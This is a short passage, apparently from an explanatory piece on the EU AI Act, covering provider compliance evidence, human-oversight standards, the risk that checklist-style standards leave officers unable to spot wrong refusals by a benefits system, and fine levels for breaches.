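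The provider must be able to show on request that its system meets the Act's requirements, so the regulator needn't build that part of the case alone. Once a standard on human oversight exists, however, a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply. If the standard is mostly a checklist of features, the regulator will have to show that a system with every required feature still leaves its overseers unable to notice a wrong refusal.

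Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), so a software company has good reason to test its screens on real officers before selling them. The benefits agency may be at less risk of a fine, because the Act lets each country decide whether its public authorities can be fined.
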